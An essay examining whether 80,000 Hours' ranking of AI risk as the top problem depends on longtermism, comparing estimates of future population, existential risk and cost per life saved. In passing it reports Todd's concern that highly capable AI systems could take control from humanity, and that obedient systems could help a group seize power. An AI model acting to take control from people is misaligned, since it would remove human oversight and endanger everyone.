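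*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), relies on this possibility. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that civilisation can ever become almost perfectly safe, and only a 10% chance that, if we avoid one catastrophe, we would avoid all the others before reaching that point. That makes reducing risk a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell similarly argues that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous.

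The arithmetic is right. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at one in six forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in 10,000 after this century. Todd's effort would save an expected 5.8 billion people, roughly 18 times as many as if the risk were certain to stay at one in six.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a December 2025 post, Thorstad replies that longtermists haven't justified the 1% probability. Their argument requires the risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million years or more. We can invent any number of equally momentous futures, such as one in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone for ages. Most of them must be extremely improbable, because they can't all come true.

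Yet Thorstad has also accepted, in a forum comment, that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. To deny that chance, we would have to be almost certain that no technological civilisation can make itself safe, and it's hard to see what could justify that. His better argument is that uncertainty about the time of perils is only one of several reasons to discount the value of reducing risk. Longtermists also have to allow for smaller populations, the chance that their work fails and doubts about their moral theory. Each may reduce the estimated value by several orders of magnitude, so together they could make even a huge estimate small.

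### Changing where the future goes

A long future doesn't help the case for longtermism if our influence on it fades quickly. Greaves calls this possibility the washing-out hypothesis, and it is why she sometimes doubts longtermism. Suppose humanity lasts another million years, and call the first thousand the near future. The rest is about a thousand times as long, so an action does more good there if its average yearly effect is more than about a thousandth of its yearly effect in the near future. Most actions fall far short of that. Snapping your fingers, for example, might hurt slightly for a few seconds but has no predictable effect after that.

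Greaves and MacAskill think the exceptions are actions that push the world into one lasting state instead of another. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity won't evolve again, and may last a very long time if it survives. Todd preferred path changes to speed-ups for the same reason. He added in 2017 that the world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on research and development, so a few more people working on it would make little difference.

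Fenwick's first approach, reducing extinction risk, includes safeguards against accidental nuclear launches, vaccines that work against many pathogens, and research into how AI systems work internally. Fenwick's trajectory changes are mostly ways of avoiding a lasting bad future, such as permanent totalitarian rule or factory farming on an even larger scale. Strengthening democracy and campaigning for farm animals might help, but Fenwick doesn't claim to know how to make such gains last. The other two approaches, research and capacity building, put off the question until somebody finds better options.

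The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts that people can choose the future's trajectory. In an *Asterisk* passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, she asks what share of those who tried to shape the long-term future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but developed quite different values. She adds that it has taken much trial and error to learn even the basics of what improves people's lives now, when we can see the results. She still supports work to prevent extinction, which she considers more tractable.

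Institutions can last for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill cite the King's School in Canterbury, which dates from 597, and a fund that Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, which paid out as planned two centuries later. But these examples don't answer Piper, because it is much easier for a trust to release money on schedule than for a society to preserve its founders' values, and even 1,400 years is very short compared with the periods longtermists care about.

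The case for work to prevent extinction depends heavily on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill compare several projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. If there are 10²⁴ people to come, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 300,000 future lives, and $100 spent on preparing health systems for pandemics adds 200 million. If there are only 10¹⁴, those figures fall to 0.00003 and 0.02, both lower than the figure for bednets.

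Only work on AI does more good per dollar than the nets on all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, with the equivalent of 100 lives saved per $100 even on the smallest. But that figure depends on their guesses that an AI catastrophe this century has at least a 0.1% chance of happening and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They regard these guesses as conservative but admit they have no hard quantitative evidence. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurs in every century, the smallest estimate falls from 100 lives to about 0.06. That is still roughly twice what the nets achieve, but a small error in either guess could reverse the ranking.

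### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think we can't tell which actions help, although the estimates so far assume we can. Since tiny delays affect who is born, going to the shops on Thursday instead of Friday might lead to the birth of the next Gandhi or the next Stalin. Greaves and MacAskill answer that these possibilities cancel out, because we have no more reason to expect the next Gandhi if we go on Thursday than if we go on Friday.

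The problem is harder when we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Giving cash to a poor family helps them now, but it may also contribute to economic growth, which could make the world more stable or bring dangerous technologies sooner. Fenwick borrows Greaves's reply that this is a problem for nearly everything we do, and that longtermism may be the best response to it. If we deflect an asteroid that would otherwise have killed everyone, we know that humanity still has a future, which is a very important long-term consequence.

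That is true, but only because we know from the example that the asteroid is coming and that we deflect it. In practice, somebody first has to decide whether to develop the technology. According to Thorstad, Ord thinks this would be a bad idea, because people would probably use the technology for mining or war, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than to need to turn one away. Yet Fenwick cites NASA's deflection tests as an example of how to reduce extinction risk.

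Mogensen argues in "Maximal Cluelessness" that the problem also affects work to prevent extinction. He suggests that when evidence is this thin, it may be wrong to assign each outcome a single probability, and we should consider a range of reasonable ones. One option is then clearly better than another only if it is better on every probability in the range. Work to prevent extinction might do enormous good on some of those probabilities and harm on others, because it could backfire or the future it protects could be terrible. If so, we can't say that it is better than giving to an ordinary charity.

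Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range is that wide. For $100 spent on AI safety to save only 0.001 lives, there would have to be just 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it. They also think it's too pessimistic to suppose that safety work is as likely to do harm as good. Most people would probably agree with them on each of these points separately. But these are judgements about which probabilities are reasonable, and Mogensen thinks we're in a poor position to make them. Greaves and MacAskill also acknowledge that their case is less clear once we allow a range of probabilities.

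They also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of encouraging science. We may be missing something equally important. They answer that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and still do what looks best on the information we have. This defends the medieval longtermists as rational, but it gives us little confidence that they would have helped.

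### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cast a spell that will torture everyone who has ever lived unless you hand over your wallet. You can't be completely certain that he is lying, and the harm would be so great that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh losing $40. Almost everyone would still keep the wallet, and critics suspect that longtermists rely on the same reasoning as the mugger.

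Fenwick answers that the probabilities are far higher than in Pascal's mugging, citing Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. This helps, but the argument needs the risk to be high this century, so that work to reduce it has a reasonable chance of mattering, and then to fall sharply. Otherwise, humanity could expect to last only a few more centuries.

A single person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is much lower than one in six. Fenwick points out that we wear seatbelts against small risks, and that a large group can achieve what none of its members could alone. Todd's toy model supports this, with individual probabilities that are small but not absurd. If 5,000 people share his 55% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point, each of them lowers it by about one in a million, which is close to the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride.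 Including his 5% chance that the long future happens brings the figure to about one in 18 million.

Donors are less likely to make a difference. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply that a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, and they accept that people rarely act on chances that small. They count this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die.

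It's difficult to reject such gambles without accepting something else that seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of bets, each very slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a far bigger prize. If you accept every step, you end up preferring a minute chance of a vast prize to a certain good outcome. To avoid that, you have to refuse a step somewhere because of a trivial drop in the odds, however large the prize. Greaves and MacAskill therefore tend to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, and says it would look much more seriously at other priorities if the chance of reducing these risks were negligible.

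## Does 80,000 Hours need this argument to rank AI risk first?

Longtermism by itself implies nothing about AI. Someone who accepted every premise of Fenwick's article but expected AI to remain quite limited would worry about nuclear weapons or pandemics instead. To rank AI first, 80,000 Hours has to add claims about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how many people are already working on the problem. Those claims might be enough to justify the ranking even without counting future generations.

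### From future generations to AI

*A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, a 2026 chapter from Todd's careers book, gives a recent version of the reasoning. Todd begins with the broken glass example and adds that future people, like farmed animals, can't vote or buy things, so the present system neglects them. He then compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. If only people alive today matter, the second war is about 1% worse, with 8 billion deaths instead of 7.92 billion. If later generations matter too, it is far worse, because none of them will ever live.

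A longtermist should therefore look for dangers that could end civilisation or leave it permanently worse off. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* adds that people can now cause their own extinction, as well as face natural threats. Focusing on these dangers changes how some familiar problems rank. Most people who think about later generations think first of climate change. Todd expects it to be hugely destructive, but he finds nothing in the UN climate panel's latest assessment to suggest it would destroy civilisation, and he puts worldwide climate finance at about $1.6 trillion. Spending to prevent the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion.

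AI ranks first because Todd thinks systems much more capable than people could take control from us, and that a company or government could use obedient systems to seize power and keep it. He estimates that only about 1,000 people research how to control advanced AI and make it act as intended. Only tens of people focus directly on stopping someone from using it to concentrate power.

80,000 Hours compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which Todd calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. The three multiply together:

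good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Future generations affect only the first factor. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but one gets a hundredth of the other's funding, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the less-funded problem.

Todd estimates that working on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as working on a typical American social issue, and that working on AI risk plausibly does another 100 times as much. His reasons for the second figure are that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment as global health and that its scale is existential. But the difference in investment could account for a factor of 100 on its own. Earlier in the chapter, he says that a problem affecting the future could involve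 millions of times more people than one affecting only the present. Using that number would have put AI risk much further ahead, unless it is also far less tractable. He admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure. Still, his final estimate depends much less on the size of the future than his argument does.

### A decade at the top

80,000 Hours started with global poverty and then looked into factory farming. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. It has ranked AI risk as the top problem since 2016. Todd recalls that a neural network mastered the board game Go that year, much sooner than expected.

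For years 80,000 Hours also advised on many other problems. In March 2025, its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced a greater focus on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn the wide range of tasks people can. 80,000 Hours thought it "plausible" that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were set. It kept its old articles online but told readers not to expect new ones on unrelated topics.

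80,000 Hours revised its ranking in June 2025. According to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, its main AI entry had mostly been about systems whose goals conflict with ours, and it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It also removed three entries, on building effective altruism, improving institutions' decisions and researching global priorities, because it thought ranking ways of solving problems alongside the problems was confusing. In September 2026 the longtermism article still showed an older list of top problems.

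In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours calls the dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It includes longtermism among its foundational assumptions, along with impartial concern for wellbeing and respect for ordinary moral constraints. It then gives five separate, empirical reasons for focusing on AI:

- AI that can do most economically valuable mental work is likely by 2040, and may come much sooner. 80,000 Hours says it chose a conservative date so that the page wouldn't go out of date.
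- Such systems could transform the world faster than we can prepare for.
- The result could be extinction, or a humanity that can no longer shape its own future.
- Only a few thousand people work on the problem.
- People can still influence the laws and institutions that will govern AI.

The history suggests that these empirical views have driven the changes. The article's main claim weakened between 2017 and 2023. From roughly 2017 to 2026, AI went from first place on a list to the focus of almost the whole organisation. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that its values hadn't changed at all. But a premise can be necessary even if it stays the same for ten years, so we can't tell from the history whether the ranking would survive without longtermism.

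### If only people alive today counted

Several people in effective altruism argued in 2022 that AI risk would be a priority even without longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, thought that debating the value of future people was an inefficient way to make someone care about a danger that might soon kill them and everyone they know. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI, or a 0.1% chance from engineered pandemics, was enough reason to work on those risks.

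Todd gives the example of Nanda, who was sceptical about longtermism as a maths undergraduate but came to think that AGI posed a real risk to people alive today. Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally.

The danger to people alive today could be large. Todd cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was over 5%. If all of those outcomes were extinction, that would mean about 400 million deaths in expectation. But to show that working on AI does more good than working on malaria, we also need to know how much risk a given amount of money or work removes.

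Governments can justify spending a lot to reduce existential risk without appealing to longtermism. Todd set out the reasoning in a 2021 newsletter about the researcher Carl Shulman's views. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation. The US government will usually spend more than $5 million to save a life, so it should be willing to pay up to $16.5 trillion for that reduction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of the Oxford volume, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

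80,000 Hours has to meet a harder test because its readers could give to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people. Those charities save lives for thousands of dollars instead of millions. Todd applied this test in a comment on Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), an EA Forum reply to Alexander, Nanda and others.

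Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 78 million of the 7.8 billion people alive today. At about $3,000 per life, GiveWell's charities would need $234 billion to save that many. If we can cut the risk by that much for less, we save present lives more cheaply than those charities do, even if future people count for nothing. The table shows how the comparison changes with the price.

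| Cost of cutting the risk by one point | Cost per present life saved | Compared with $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $130 | 23 times cheaper |
| $100 billion | $1,300 | 2.3 times cheaper |
| $234 billion | $3,000 | the same |
| $700 billion | $9,000 | 3 times dearer |

Todd thought the first point might cost as little as $10 billion, because the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the most valuable work. The next point might cost more than $100 billion, because early donors fund the best projects and later ones have to choose from what remains.

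Todd's best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. An extra dollar then does a tenth as much good when the total is $10 billion as when it is $1 billion, and a hundredth as much at $100 billion. He expected total spending to reach tens of billions over the next few decades, and maybe hundreds. A new donor would be adding to that total, so the value of their donation depends on how much good the last projects funded would do.

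Suppose the best early work is 23 times as good as GiveWell's charities. Later work would still be about twice as good if returns fell tenfold, but only about a quarter as good if they fell a hundredfold. In the second case, anyone who cares only about people alive today should fund malaria nets instead. Todd therefore agreed that making existential risk the top priority probably depends on caring about future people, for example by valuing them at 10 to 100 times the present generation. If they are valued at ten times the present generation, the benefit of preventing extinction is eleven times as large, and work that was a quarter as good as malaria nets becomes more than twice as good.

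Todd calls this a "moderate weight" on longtermism, and it is moderate compared with Fenwick's forty quadrillion future people, who are five million times the present population. But Todd's condition might not be met. In Thorstad's model, a permanent risk of 10% per century leaves only nine times as many future people as are alive now, which is just below Todd's range even if each of them counts in full.

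### How good are the estimates?

Lifland compared the cost of several ways to save a present life or do something equally valuable. AI safety was the cheapest at $375, compared with $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for preventing pandemics and $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. But Lifland regarded the results as roughly equal, because many of the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

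For AI, Lifland started with an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He guessed that the spending would last 30 years, took Ord's figure of 10% for the total risk, and assumed that "1%" meant a hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, $3 billion would save 8 million people. For pandemics, the paper he used implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, or 23 times GiveWell's figure. He divided that cost by about a hundred, partly because the paper called its estimate conservative.

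The "1%" in Todd's 2026 chapter has a similar problem. Todd writes that lowering a risk to everyone's life by 1% does as much good as saving roughly 80 million people. That is right if 1% means one percentage point, but cutting a 5% risk by a hundredth, to 4.95%, does as much good as saving roughly 4 million.

Alexander had argued that hard choices between existential risk and poverty would rarely come up. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell-style charities could save for about $30 million, and he thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland was less sure. At $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. That is only three times the most that one proposed fund hoped to pay, and a difference that small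 could easily come from errors in the estimates.

Even Shulman and Thornley can't show that their argument works for donors. On their more optimistic calculations, reducing existential risk saves a present life for about $9,000, while malaria prevention could save two for the same money. But if a $26 billion programme (about the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money) cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million people for $325 each. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 30, mostly because of a guess about how much risk the money would remove, and there is very little evidence for any such guess.

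In the comments under Lifland's post, Alexander eventually conceded that his own longtermism rested on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". This is also Todd's reason for thinking that a war that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills 99%. Someone can hold this view without multiplying quadrillions of people by tiny probabilities, but it is still a judgement about the future.

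Howie Lempel, who succeeded Todd as chief executive of 80,000 Hours, tweeted in 2022 that if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years, he probably wouldn't work on existential risk and would choose global poverty or animal welfare instead. He later warned people not to read much into a quick tweet, and said he would be more confident in that choice if the future held only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. That is close to Todd's threshold, so two successive heads of the organisation thought its top priority depended on future people counting for something. 80,000 Hours likewise says that factory farming and global health might be more promising if it is wrong about AI.

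### Which dangers, and how soon?

The present-generation argument is also strongest for the risk that AI kills everyone. A small group that used AI to take power permanently might kill relatively few people, and much of the harm would fall on later generations living under its rule. The case for working on power grabs, which 80,000 Hours now ranks near the top, therefore depends more on concern for future people.

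They also affect how AI compares with pandemics. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2022 that even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave some survivors who could rebuild, while hostile AI would not. For people alive today, a disaster that kills 99.99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills them all. But a longtermist has a strong reason to put AI first even if the pandemic is somewhat more likely.

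Longtermists don't all have to choose AI, either. In his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd distinguished urgent from patient longtermism and, as he had in 2013, targeted from broad work. Urgent longtermists think the next few decades are unusually dangerous and want to reduce the risks now. Patient longtermists expect better opportunities later, so they would rather save money or build knowledge and influence. 80,000 Hours' present strategy is mostly urgent and targeted. A patient longtermist could agree with everything Fenwick says about future generations and still advise readers to invest their money and wait.

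Shorter AI timelines make waiting less attractive. Todd reports that since 2020 the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five. If AGI is five years away, money saved for the 2050s will arrive too late to influence how companies build it.

An early arrival also strengthens the case based on people alive today, because more of them would be among the victims. An earlier EA Forum post, *the person affecting value of existential risk reduction*, helps to show by how much. It estimates that if everyone had died at once, the 7.6 billion people then alive would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. It then assumes a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that cuts this risk by a hundredth. On these assumptions, the programme would cost about $10,000 for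 each year of life saved. The figure is so high partly because most of the people it counts would have died anyway by the later decades.

If the whole risk came in the next year or two, the same $100 billion would save each year of life for about $4,000. If the risk were also 10% instead of 1%, each year would cost $400. That is very cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services, but GiveWell's charities save a child's life for $3,000, or $50 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. To help people alive today more cost-effectively than those charities, AI safety work would have to reduce the risk much more cheaply than the programme in this example.

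Short timelines could help with that too, since spending would have less time to grow to the hundreds of billions at which Todd expected poor returns. But new research would also have less time to produce anything useful.

Someone who counts only people alive today might even want AGI sooner. Todd expects advanced AI to bring new treatments for disease, and many people who are now old or ill will die if those treatments take another 20 years. For a longtermist, a 20-year delay is a small loss if it makes a good future even slightly more likely. Both might choose a career in AI and still disagree about whether to slow its development.
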